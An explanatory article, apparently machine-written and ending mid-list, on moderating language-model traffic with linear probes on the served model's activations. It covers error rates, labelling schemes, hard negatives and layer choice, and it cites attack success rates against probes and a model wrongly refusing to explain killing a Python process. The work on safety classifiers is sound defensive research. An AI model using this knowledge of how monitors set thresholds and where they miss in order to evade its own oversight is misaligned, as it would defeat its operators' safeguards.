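# Content moderation as supervised classification on a language model's internal representations

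## Moderation as a classification problem, and what a model's activations are

Content moderation means reviewing and filtering content against a policy. Online platforms moderate what people post. Services built on language models moderate the messages users send, called prompts, and the model's responses. Much of this work is text classification. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of harmful content and language models, defines text classification as assigning predefined labels to a text.

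The classifier can be a second language model that examines every message, or it can be a probe, a far smaller classifier whose input is the numbers a language model computes while it processes text. The model that answers the user (here, the served model) computes those numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little work, and training the probe leaves the served model unchanged. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its results informed the probes that Google runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of a probe-based system on a month of production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

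### One request through a moderated service

A moderated service has to check replies as well as prompts, because a harmless prompt can get a harmful reply. Suppose a user types "How do you buy a tiger in America?", an example from *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). A classifier checks the prompt before the served model answers, and passes it because asking how to buy an animal breaks no rule. In the example, the served model replies, "Go to the zoo, steal one." A second check flags this reply for encouraging a crime, so the service withholds it and shows a refusal, though it would have let through a reply about permits.

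Inan and colleagues accordingly label the prompt safe and the response unsafe, and treat the two checks as separate tasks. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Legilimens* that stopping at an unsafe prompt, before the model replies, saves computation but turns away some users whom the model would have answered safely. Checking the response instead avoids those refusals but uses more computation. A service can also score the response repeatedly during generation and stop it midway, or send a suspicious item to a classifier that uses more computation instead of refusing immediately.

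### The task in symbols

Each of these checks has the same mathematical form. There is a set of examples x, each with a label y, where y = 1 means that the text breaks the policy and y = 0 means that it does not. People or other models supply the labels. A scoring function s(x) turns a text into a number p between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the function's parameters until the scores agree with the labels as closely as possible. The usual measure of disagreement, and the one that Wu and colleagues use, is the cross-entropy loss:

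loss(p, y) = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For a harmful example (y = 1), only the first term contributes to the loss. The loss is about 0.11 for a score of 0.9, 0.69 for a score of 0.5, and 2.3 for a score of 0.1. Because confident mistakes produce a large loss, training discourages confident scores that the training data don't support.

To turn a score into a decision, the service uses a threshold τ and flags the text when s(x) > τ. Training does not determine τ, so someone has to choose it. The same scores can support a strict service or a lenient one, depending on that choice.

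Wu and colleagues split the scoring function into two parts, a step that leads directly to probes. A portion of the served model turns text into numbers, and a small classifier turns those numbers into a score. They train only the classifier, which has between roughly 8,000 and 4.7 million parameters, while the models that supply its input have six or seven billion. The hope is that the large model has already done the hard part of interpreting the text.

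### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model gives each token a starting vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a new vector for every token, called the token's activation, or hidden state, at that layer.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the update in one line. If h(t, l) is the activation of token t at layer l, then

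h(t, l) = h(t, l − 1) + Attn(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

The attention term, Attn, brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it. The MLP term (multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network) transforms each token's vector separately. Each layer adds both terms to the previous layer's output, so the vector accumulates information from layer to layer.

In the models most relevant here, a token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "How do you buy a tiger in America?", the activation at "tiger" can depend on "How do you buy a" but not on "in America", while the activation at the final question mark can depend on the whole question. Wang and colleagues can therefore represent an entire prompt with one vector, the last token's activation at the last layer. Some other choices of layer and token work better.

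There are many activations to choose from. Wu and colleagues use Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta that has 32 layers and computes 4,096 activation values per token at each layer. If each of the eight words in the tiger question is one token and the question mark is another, the model computes 9 × 32 × 4,096 values for the question, or about 1.18 million.

Generating a response produces more activations. An output layer at the top of the stack converts the last token's activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The service picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker. Each token of the response therefore has its own activations, which depend on the prompt and everything written so far. A classifier that takes these activations as input has access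 to the context of the question, at least in principle, without being given the question again.

### The simplest probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation h by a learned weight, adds up the results, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant called the bias, and σ is the sigmoid function. For one layer of Llama 2 7B, the probe has 4,096 weights and one bias. The weights define a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space. Activations far along that direction get scores near 1, and those far the other way get scores near 0. Between them is a flat boundary where p is 0.5.

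Fitting w and b with the cross-entropy loss is logistic regression, a standard method in statistics. For a single example, the derivative of the loss with respect to w is (p − y)h. Each training step therefore adds a multiple of h to w if the example is harmful and subtracts one if it is harmless, in proportion to the size of the error, |p − y|.

For example, if h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the weighted sum, including the bias, is 1.5 and the score is 0.82. If the example is harmless, the error is 0.82, and a step of size 0.1 changes the weights to about (1.34, 0.58) and the bias to about −1.08. The same example now scores 0.73. Thousands of such corrections, over many examples, position the boundary between harmful and harmless.

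The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the best solution. The classifier can still overfit. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many directions separate a small training set by chance but fail on new examples, so developers hold back some examples for testing and often penalise large weights.

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the idea in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what happens inside networks that classify images. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system, which measure it without altering it. They fitted a separate probe after each main stage of ResNet-50, an image network, to predict what a picture showed. The error on held-out pictures was 99% for a probe on the raw input and fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% at the last stage.

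Alain and Bengio explain that result by pointing out that a layer can change how easily a simple classifier uses information about the picture, though it cannot add information that the layer below lacked. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same image file printed as raw code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could not use it to recognize the lion quickly. Moderation with probes relies on a similar assumption, that the served model's layers put the difference between harmful and harmless text into a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

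If a probe classifies its test data accurately, some direction in the activations separates the two sets of examples. That direction may correspond to harm, or to something that happened to accompany harm in the data. In another experiment, Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training the network, and the random layers alone brought the probe's error down from 8% to 2%. A probe can therefore score well even where the network has learned nothing.

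Published moderation systems differ in which activations they use and which classifier they train. Kramár and colleagues take activations from a middle layer and try small neural networks as well as linear probes. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations of all layers into one long vector. Wang and colleagues fit a support vector machine, another method for finding a separating boundary. Most of these systems also need a pooling rule to combine scores into one decision, since a probe applied to every token produces many scores.

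### From moderation models to probes

Moderation classifiers existed before anyone used the served model's activations. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes the one behind OpenAI's moderation service. The team started with a small GPT model and replaced the output layer that predicts the next token with eight small neural networks, one for each category, such as violence, self-harm or hateful threats. Each of these "heads" takes the model's last-layer output and returns a score for its category. The team then trained the model further on labelled text, which specialized its internal vectors for moderation.

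A year later, Inan and colleagues at Meta released Llama Guard, a guard model, which is a separate language model whose only task is to judge prompts or responses. They argued that existing tools did not distinguish what a user asks from what an assistant answers, and that each tool enforced one fixed policy. Llama Guard, built on Llama 2 7B, takes the policy and the conversation as input and generates the text "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated. The probability of the first word serves as the score. A developer can change the policy by editing the instructions.

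Both designs apply a simple classifier to a network's internal vectors. A language model's output layer is a linear map, so a guard model's choice between "safe" and "unsafe" depends on a weighted sum of its last activations. The designs differ in which network produces the activations. OpenAI's classifier and Llama Guard each require a complete extra pass over the text by a model trained for moderation. A probe on the served model uses the activations of a model trained to be a good assistant, and only the weighted sum is new.

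This approach also has drawbacks. Only someone with access to the served model's internals can build the probe, which in practice means the company that runs the model, or anyone if the weights are public. A new version of the served model computes different activations, so the developer has to fit the probe again. The policy enters only through the labelled examples, so changing it requires new labels and new training rather than an edit to written instructions.

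### Error rates when harm is rare

Moderation research reports two error rates for a classifier: the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items it flags, and the false negative rate, which is the share of harmful items it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate, but it raises the false negative rate or leaves it unchanged.

A third measure, the AUC (also AUROC), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC stands for "area under the curve", because this probability equals the area under a plot of the share of harmful items caught against the share of harmless items wrongly flagged, across all thresholds.

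For a live service, the false positive rate usually decides whether a classifier is usable, because harmless exchanges far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 exchanges (an exchange is a prompt with its response) are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will flag 95 harmful exchanges and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 9% of its flags are correct. The table keeps the 95% fixed and varies the false positive rate.

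| False positive rate | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

Halving the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.05% nearly doubles the share of flags that are correct. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges instead of 95, with the false positive rate still at 0.1%, would raise that share only from 8.7% to 9.1%. A developer can lower the false positive rate by raising the threshold, but the classifier would then normally miss some of the 95 harmful exchanges it had caught. Lowering the rate without missing more of them requires a classifier that better separates harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

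Whether one harmful exchange in 10,000 is a realistic rate depends on the policy and the service. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful threats in 0.017%, or 4 and 1.7 per 10,000. Across all their categories, 3.4% of randomly selected samples carried some undesired label. At the same error rates, a classifier for a broad policy will therefore be right in a larger share of its flags than one for a narrow and severe category.

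Test sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful items. Nearly half of the prompts that Inan and colleagues labelled for Llama Guard were unsafe. On a test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, the classifier from the example, with the same error rates, would flag 950 harmful items and one harmless one, so 99.9% of its flags would be right.

Accuracy is misleading here because it ranks a system that never flags anything above a useful classifier. The system that flags nothing classifies 99.99% of the million exchanges correctly. The classifier that catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones makes about 1,005 mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.90%. Markov and colleagues saw the same effect when they audited their human labellers, whose agreement with the auditors was high simply because most samples were harmless.

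AUC avoids that problem but has another. If 1% of harmless exchanges score above every harmful exchange and the other 99% score below every one, the AUC is 0.99. Yet any threshold low enough to catch a single harmful exchange also flags at least 1% of the harmless traffic, or 10,000 exchanges in the million. When harm is rare, the part of the curve that matters is the far left, where the false positive rate is a small fraction of a percent. AUC summarizes the whole curve, so it is a poor measure of performance there.

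Developers therefore set thresholds with false positives in mind. For most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues choose the threshold at which a classifier flags 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues, who look for requests for help with cyberattacks, minimise a weighted sum of error rates instead. Errors on ordinary traffic get a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. False positives on harmless security questions that closely resemble attacks get a weight of only 2, because the team can accept some of those. (Their explanation is that "true negatives are very rare", presumably a slip for true positives.)

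When one request in 10,000 is an attack, weights of 50 on the false positive rate and 5 on the false negative rate still put safety ahead of convenience. Per million requests, one percentage point on the false positive rate is about 10,000 false alarms, while one point on the false negative rate is one missed attack. The weights therefore treat one missed attack as roughly as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

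In production, Anthropic's probe-based system flagged 0.05% of queries. Since some of those flags may have been correct, the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% reported for an earlier Anthropic system. Their side-by-side comparison shows a smaller difference, with 0.073% for the previous generation, and 0.038% and 0.036% for two newer designs that use no probe and need far more compute. On those figures, the probe mainly reduced the compute needed for a low refusal rate.

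## Where the labels come from

Training a probe takes thousands of labeled examples. To produce them, someone has to turn a written policy into a set of labels, define each label, and apply the labels to texts.

### From a policy to categories

Published definitions of harm differ. Zhang and colleagues list several for toxic content. Google's Jigsaw unit includes disrespectful remarks that drive people out of a conversation, while a definition from 2020 requires severe, aggressive or insulting language. A curt, rude comment could be toxic under Jigsaw's definition but not under the 2020 one. Categories also overlap. A threat can be both toxic and harassing, so a scheme with several categories often needs a separate yes-or-no label for each.

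The simplest scheme is binary, with each text labeled harmful or not. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) use it in *WildGuard* for WildGuardMix, a public dataset of prompts and responses. They listed 13 risk categories in four groups (privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses) and used them to generate a wide range of prompts. But the guard model they trained on the data predicts only whether a text is harmful, not which category it belongs to.

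Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from the Qwen team, combines categories with grades. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine categories, from violence and self-harm to copyright violation. One of them, jailbreak, applies only to prompts. Each text also gets a grade of safe, controversial or unsafe. The controversial grade is for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which application's rules apply.

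Anthropic's classifiers cover a much narrower range of content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a binary scheme for chemical weapons alone. Its list of harmless topics includes creating a bomb and hacking into a computer system, because other safeguards have to handle those. A request for bomb-making instructions is therefore unsafe under Qwen3Guard's policy but harmless under this one. Each label is correct under its own policy, but a developer who merged the two datasets would be training a probe on contradictory labels for nearly identical requests.

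### How Qwen3Guard's middle grade came about

Few examples in the Qwen team's data had a "controversial" label, so the team had to create more. The team had noticed that the mix of training examples shifts a model's classifications. When it doubled the share of safe examples, the model began to pass borderline texts that it had previously flagged.

The team used this effect to find borderline cases. It split the training data into two halves and trained two models on the first half, with different ratios of safe to unsafe examples, so that one model was strict and the other loose. Both models then labelled the second half. Where they disagreed, the team changed the label to "controversial". It then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure. (The report says that the strict model got more safe examples, which contradicts the effect just described. The two descriptions are probably the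 wrong way round.)

The middle grade therefore marks texts whose verdict changes when the training mix changes. People may disagree about the same texts, but the procedure doesn't test that. The middle grade lets a service count controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode) without retraining. A probe offers a similar choice through its threshold. To train a probe on three grades, a developer has to decide whether to label controversial examples 0, 1 or something in between, or to drop them.

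### Three labels for one exchange

*The Forgotten Shield* (2026), a paper on medical models, gives an example in which a user asks how to make a bomb and the assistant declines. Qwen3Guard classifies the response as "Safe", and a separate label marks it as a refusal. The prompt is unsafe under the same policy. The table compares this exchange with four others, including the tiger question from Llama Guard.

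| Exchange | Prompt harmful? | Response harmful? | Refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how to make a bomb; the model declines | yes | no | yes |
| Asks how to make a bomb; the model explains | yes | yes | no |
| Asks how to buy a tiger; the model suggests stealing one | no | yes | no |
| Asks how to kill a Python process; the model declines | no | no | yes |
| Asks how to kill a Python process; the model explains | no | no | no |

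The Python question comes from Rao and colleagues, who use it to show why refusal needs its own label. Killing a process means stopping a program, so a model that refuses because it takes "killing" literally has made a mistake. The refusal is as harmless as the correct answer, so a label for response harm cannot distinguish the two.

Rao and colleagues also tested how well a response-harm label substitutes for a refusal label. For guard models with no refusal output, they counted every response the model labeled "safe" as a refusal. They scored the results with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are right and the share of positive items found, on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama Guard 2 scored 90.8 for response harm but 64.1 for refusal. Its refusal score was 85.0 on harmful prompts alone, where a safe response usually is a refusal.

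The same confusion can damage a probe's training data. If a developer has labels only for prompts and copies them onto the responses, every refusal of a harmful request is labeled harmful, and the probe learns to flag refusals. Labeling whole exchanges requires an explicit rule for refused requests. Sharma and colleagues' instruction to their input classifier covers any dialogue that provides or requests dangerous information, so the request counts even if the model declines.

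### Human annotators and their disagreement

For the test portion of WildGuardMix, Rao and colleagues began with 1,725 exchanges and had three people label each one independently for prompt harm, response harm and refusal. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the share of annotator pairs that agree, and C is the share that would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.50 for response harm and 0.72 for refusal, which is easier to recognise than harm. If both answers were equally common, C would be 0.5, and pairs would have agreed about 78%, 75% and 86% of the time.

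Rao and colleagues kept the majority label. How much this helps depends on why people disagree. If every text has a correct label and each annotator independently gets it wrong 15% of the time, two annotators will agree on about 75% of texts, which matches the figure for response harm, and a majority of three will be wrong on only about 6%. But if people disagree because the policy is unclear, the majority label only records which reading was more common among three people. Adding annotators would make that label more stable but wouldn't clarify the policy.

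The team also dropped texts on which no two annotators agreed, which could happen because "unsure" was an allowed answer. It then ran GPT-4 on the rest and inspected the mismatches by hand. These steps remove mistakes, but they also remove some of the hardest texts, which a live service still has to classify.

### Public datasets

The training portion of WildGuardMix has 86,759 items, made up of 48,783 prompts alone and 37,976 prompts with responses. People did not label most of them. To get responses, Rao and colleagues instructed a range of language models either to refuse or to comply, so each response started with an intended label. GPT-4 then labelled the results, and the team moved items whose labels did not match the intended ones. In a check of 500 items, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 92% of items for prompt harm, 95% for refusal and 82% for response harm.

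Another 1,888 prompts came from real conversations, with labels from OpenAI's moderation service. On the WildGuardMix test set, that service has an F1 of only 12.1 for prompt harm, so its labels poorly match the policy used to label the rest of the data. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that much of the text is synthetic and that the responses come from a fixed set of models whose outputs may not be typical.

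Three other public datasets often appear in comparisons. ToxicChat contains prompts from real users. BeaverTails has labels for response harm only. Aegis 2.0, a successor to Aegis, has labels for prompts and responses. Rao and colleagues think existing test sets, including ToxicChat, BeaverTails and the first Aegis, contain too few prompts written to deceive a model, especially harmless ones.

A less visible fault is that the datasets follow different policies. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* makes this measurable, because the model's controversial cases can be counted as either safe or unsafe. The table gives F1 scores for the largest version, which has eight billion parameters.

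| Test set | Text judged | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | prompts | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation test set | prompts | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | prompts | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | prompts | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuardMix | prompts | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 | responses | 86.1 | 86.4 |
| BeaverTails | responses | 86.6 | 85.5 |
| WildGuardMix | responses | 78.9 | 77.3 |

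Counting borderline prompts as unsafe gains 15 points on Aegis and loses 14 on ToxicChat. No single binary classifier could do well on both. (The report's headline averages use whichever mode scores better on each test set, which flatters Qwen3Guard, since a service has to choose one mode in advance.)

The two modes differ much less on responses than on prompts. The Qwen team suggests that in some datasets borderline prompts are allowed on the assumption that the model will answer them safely, while in others they are blocked before the model sees them. Labeling a response involves less guesswork because the model has already answered.

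Classifiers also tend to do best on data from their own developers. In Rao and colleagues' tests, BeaverDam, a classifier from the same paper as BeaverTails, scored 89.9 on BeaverTails and 58.4 on the responses in HarmBench, another test set. OpenAI's moderation service scored 79.0 on OpenAI's test set and 31.9 on Aegis. A developer who trains a probe on one of these datasets adopts the dataset's policy, even if that policy doesn't suit the service.

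### Data written from a constitution

A developer can choose the labels first and have a language model write texts to match, instead of collecting texts and labelling them. Sharma and colleagues start from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that describes harmful and harmless content.

1. They write the harmful rules, which cover acquiring, producing and deploying certain chemicals, and the harmless rules, which cover topics such as school chemistry, cooking and household products.
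2. A "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse, writes queries for every category in the rules.
3. The same model writes harmful and harmless responses to those queries.
4. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
5. Software multiplies the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, changing the surrounding instructions, and applying known jailbreak techniques.
6. The team adds a pool of ordinary harmless queries and responses, which it collected from contractors and not from its users.

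In this procedure, a text's label comes from the instruction that produced it, so errors arise when the text does not follow the instruction. If a model is told to write a harmful response and refuses, the refusal is still labeled "harmful". Sharma and colleagues therefore say it is crucial to filter out refusals and off-topic responses.

The harmless rules mattered as much as the harmful ones. When the team added data from the harmless rules to training that already included the pool of ordinary text, robustness to attacks improved by more than 40%. The harmless examples contain no attacks, but they help because the team sets its thresholds by the false positive rate. A classifier that confuses ordinary chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to keep false positives down, and then it misses attacks.

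Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned language models on this data, but they note that it can also train linear probes. When the policy changes, the developer can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the probe without sending thousands of texts back to annotators.

The Qwen team generated part of its 1.19 million training samples in a similar way. It wrote pairs of prompts that share wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the model would not associate "make" with harm. It generated unsafe responses with base models, which have not yet been trained to behave as assistants, because trained assistants seldom write unsafe text. Several Qwen models then voted on labels for the unlabelled items. The vote had an F1 score above 0.9 out of 1 on a set that people had labelled.

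### Soft labels from a stronger classifier

A hard label of 1 does not distinguish borderline examples from blatant ones. A soft label q is a probability, such as 0.7, that a stronger classifier assigns to the example. Replacing y with q in the cross-entropy loss makes the derivative with respect to the probe's weights (p − q)h. Training then pushes the score towards q and stops there, whereas a hard label of 1 would keep pushing it upwards.

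Cunningham and colleagues used soft labels for the probe they tested on Claude Sonnet 4. They took the synthetic data for their larger classifiers and replaced each hard label with the output of a classifier fine-tuned from the same model. In January 2026 they reported that soft and hard labels gave similar performance.

One possible reason is that, with enough examples, hard labels give a probe the same information on average as soft labels. Suppose ten examples have nearly the same activations, and seven have the hard label 1 while three have 0. The average derivative over the ten is (p − 0.7)h, the same as if each had the soft label 0.7. Soft labels should help more when data are scarce, but Cunningham and colleagues had plenty. They used only about a quarter of their dataset because adding more did not improve the probe.

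Soft labels are useful even when they don't raise accuracy, because a strong classifier can label text that nobody has reviewed, although the labels will include its mistakes.

### Hard negatives

The harmless examples in a training set determine what a classifier has to learn. Suppose a developer trains a probe on 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks and 1,000 everyday requests about recipes and travel. A probe that only detects the topic of computer security would classify every example correctly. Because none of the harmless examples are about security, training would not penalise the probe for flagging a security engineer's legitimate requests.

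Adding hard negatives, which are harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones, penalizes a classifier that detects only the topic. If 200 harmless security questions are added to the example, the topic detector misclassifies all 200, so training has to find a direction in the activations that separates attacks from other talk about security.

For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts select and label such questions. One is a request to explain how attackers exploited a flaw in web software to breach Equifax, a credit bureau, in 2017. Others are requests to review code for vulnerabilities or questions from students on security courses. The team also built harmless multi-turn conversations that develop like attacks. Labelling this material takes expertise because legitimate requests and attacks may differ very little in wording.

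Hard negatives remain difficult to classify even with such data. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flags 0.7% of ordinary short prompts in their tests and 6.7% of short hard negatives. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same job, flags 0.3% of the ordinary prompts and 14.1% of the hard negatives. The paper lists hard negatives among the training data, but its breakdown of 3,175 training prompts has no entry for them, so it is unclear how many the probes were trained on.

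Examples close to the boundary can also add noise to the data. Sharma and colleagues had a language model invent new attacks, along with harmless counterparts, but they left this material out for their chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the harmful categories. A likely explanation for the difference is label quality. Near the boundary, a small change in wording can change the correct label, and an expert can notice this when an automatic procedure may not.

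### One label for many tokens

Most of these labels apply to a whole text, but a probe can produce a score at every token. Suppose a 300-token response is labeled harmful because it turns harmful at token 201. If the developer copies that label to every token, the first 200 tokens are labeled harmful although nothing harmful has appeared yet. In a harmless response, the copied label is right for every token, so the only errors are harmless tokens labeled harmful.

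Cunningham and colleagues describe two exchanges that begin with the same harmless text. One turns harmful and is labeled 1, while the other stays harmless and is labeled 0. The activations are identical at each shared token, so the probe must give both exchanges the same score p there. The combined loss at each of these tokens is −log p − log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.5, so the probe learns to give plainly harmless text a score of 0.5. If one in ten continuations were harmful, the loss would be smallest at p = 0.1.

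The score of 0.5 is correct as a forecast of how the exchange will end but wrong as a judgement of the text so far, and a service with a low threshold would stop harmless responses because of it. Sharma and colleagues explicitly train their output classifier to forecast, predicting the label of the full response from its beginning. Cunningham and colleagues keep the exchange-level labels but change the loss so that tokens the probe scores as harmless count for little.

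*SalamahBench* (2026) describes a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that classifies the text so far after each token. Labels for that task would ideally mark where harm begins, which takes much more work than judging each exchange once.

### Can a probe be better than its labels?

It seems obvious that a probe can only be as good as the labels it learns from. For random errors this is false. Let q be the true probability that a text with given activations is harmful, and suppose annotators flip a share ε of all labels at random. The probability that such a text carries the label 1 is then

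q′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)q

With ε = 0.1, a certainly harmless text has q′ = 0.1 and a certainly harmful one has q′ = 0.9. The scores move towards the middle, but their order stays the same as long as ε is below one half. A probe with enough data can therefore rank texts correctly even when a tenth of its labels are wrong, and the developer can correct for the shift when setting the threshold. The result is exact only for a classifier flexible enough to represent q′. A linear probe may lose some accuracy, and any classifier needs more examples when the labels are noisy.

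Systematic errors, unlike random ones, depend on the content of the text. For example, annotators might label every response that contains a safety warning as a refusal, or a labelling model might overlook harm in one language. The probe can learn such a pattern from the activations as easily as it learns to detect harm, and more data with the same errors only makes it reproduce them more faithfully.

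Rao and colleagues provide some evidence on both points, although they trained a guard model rather than a probe. GPT-4 supplied or checked many of their labels, yet their model slightly outperforms GPT-4 on prompt harm in their test set, with an F1 of 88.9 against 87.9. It does worse than GPT-4 on refusal, at 88.6 against 92.4. The roughly labelled prompts from real conversations make up about 2% of the training data, but removing them lowered the model's ToxicChat score by 10.3 points. Realistic text seems to have mattered more there than accurate labels.

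An early version of Rao and colleagues' classifier often misjudged responses that answered the question but added caveats or warnings. Because the error was systematic, more data of the same kind would not have helped, so they had GPT-4 write examples of such responses.

The Qwen team gained only a little from cleaning its labels. It trained models on one half of the data, used them to correct labels in the other half, and then swapped the halves. Average F1 for the four-billion-parameter model rose by 0.5 to 1.1 points. The small gain could mean that the label errors had mostly averaged out already, or that the correcting models shared systematic errors with the labels.

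Errors in test data do not average out in this way. If 1% of the supposedly harmless test items are in fact harmful, a perfect classifier will appear to have a false positive rate of 1%, ten times the 0.1% at which Cunningham and colleagues compare their systems. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors account for some of the poor results in their own tests. When false positive rates are this low, a developer has to read the flagged items before concluding that the probe is wrong.

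## Which layers and tokens the classifier reads

The activations for a text form a grid, with a row for every layer, a column for every token and one vector in each cell. A classifier can use one cell, a row, a column or the whole grid. Most of these choices add little computation, but they affect accuracy, because a simple classifier can separate harmful from harmless text more easily in some cells than in others.

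### Early, middle and late layers

Before the first layer, a token's vector does not depend on the rest of the sentence. The vector for "kill" is the same in "kill a Python process" as in "kill a neighbour", so a probe on these vectors can do little more than detect suspicious words. Each layer adds information from the surrounding text, and at some depth the two uses of "kill" become easy to tell apart.

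In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate linear probe at every layer of Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, and tested the probes on seven moderation datasets. F1, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, peaked at about 79 in the middle layers and was lower at the last layer. Their explanation is that early layers represent words and grammar, middle layers represent meaning, and the last layers turn this into a prediction of the next token.

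The best layers vary by model. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), the best results for a version of GPT-4o came from about three quarters of the way up the model. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) applied one method to several models. The method relied mostly on the middle layers of Mistral 7B but on the final layers of OLMo2 7B.

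The choice of token may explain part of the disagreement. Jiao and colleagues average over all tokens, while Tillman and Mossing use only the last one. The last token's representation has to combine information from the whole text through attention, which may take more layers than recognising a harmful phrase at the tokens where it occurs. But Chrabąszcz and colleagues use the last token in both Mistral and OLMo2, so the model must matter too.

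A developer therefore has to search for a good layer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes a typical search, using probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. The search splits the training data into five parts, fits the probe on four, scores it on the fifth, and rotates the parts. It repeats this for different layers, penalties on large weights, and token positions. The candidate positions are the last few tokens of the chat template, the fixed markers that software places between the user's message and the reply. Each marker is the same token in every prompt, so differences between its activations come from the context.

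Searching for the best layer takes little compute because the developer can run the served model over the training texts once and store the activations. The final test needs separate data, because if a developer tries 32 layers and reports the best score, part of that layer's lead over the others is due to chance.

### Joining all the layers

A developer can also avoid the choice by joining the vectors from all L layers into one long vector:

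ψ(t) = [h(t, 1); h(t, 2); …; h(t, L)], p = σ(w·ψ(t) + b)

The weighted sum w·ψ(t) splits into w₁·h(t, 1) + … + w_L·h(t, L). The probe therefore computes one score per layer and adds them up, but training fits all the weights together.

Joining the vectors from all layers can help because it lets the probe weight each layer's update differently. The last layer's vector is the sum of the starting vector and all the layers' updates, so a probe on that vector alone has to apply the same weights to every update. In the joined version, the update from layer k gets the weights w_k + w_(k+1) + … + w_L, where w_k is the set of weights the probe applies to layer k's vector, and this sum can differ from one layer to the next. Suppose layer 10 adds a certain direction when a text is harmful, while layer 30 adds the same direction for an unrelated reason. The joined probe can count the first update and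 ignore the second, which a probe on the last layer can't do because that layer's vector contains only the total.

Cunningham and colleagues compared probes that read all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 with probes that read fewer, using about 7,000 stored exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At their usual threshold, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe on all layers, and every smaller selection of layers did worse. The result covers one model and one narrow policy, and because the attacks were stored, the attackers could not adapt to the probe.

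The joined probe adds very little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, it needs about 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 billion operations for the same token, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter. Overfitting is a bigger concern, because the probe has over 188,000 weights. A developer with only a few thousand examples may need a method with fewer free parameters.

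### Selecting numbers within each layer

SIREN, the system that Jiao and colleagues built, first discards most of the numbers in each layer and then combines the rest.

1. For each layer l, it averages the activations over all tokens of the text.
2. It fits a linear probe to these averages. The training loss includes a penalty, λ Σ |w_j|, which pushes the weights of unhelpful numbers to zero.
3. It ranks the numbers by the size of their weights and keeps the smallest set that accounts for a share η of the total weight. Jiao and colleagues call the selected numbers "safety neurons".
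4. It gives each layer a weight α = (f − f_min) / (f_max − f_min), where f is the F1 of that layer's probe on validation data, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest values for any layer.
5. It multiplies the selected numbers by their layer's α, joins them into one vector, and trains a small neural network with two or three hidden layers on the result.

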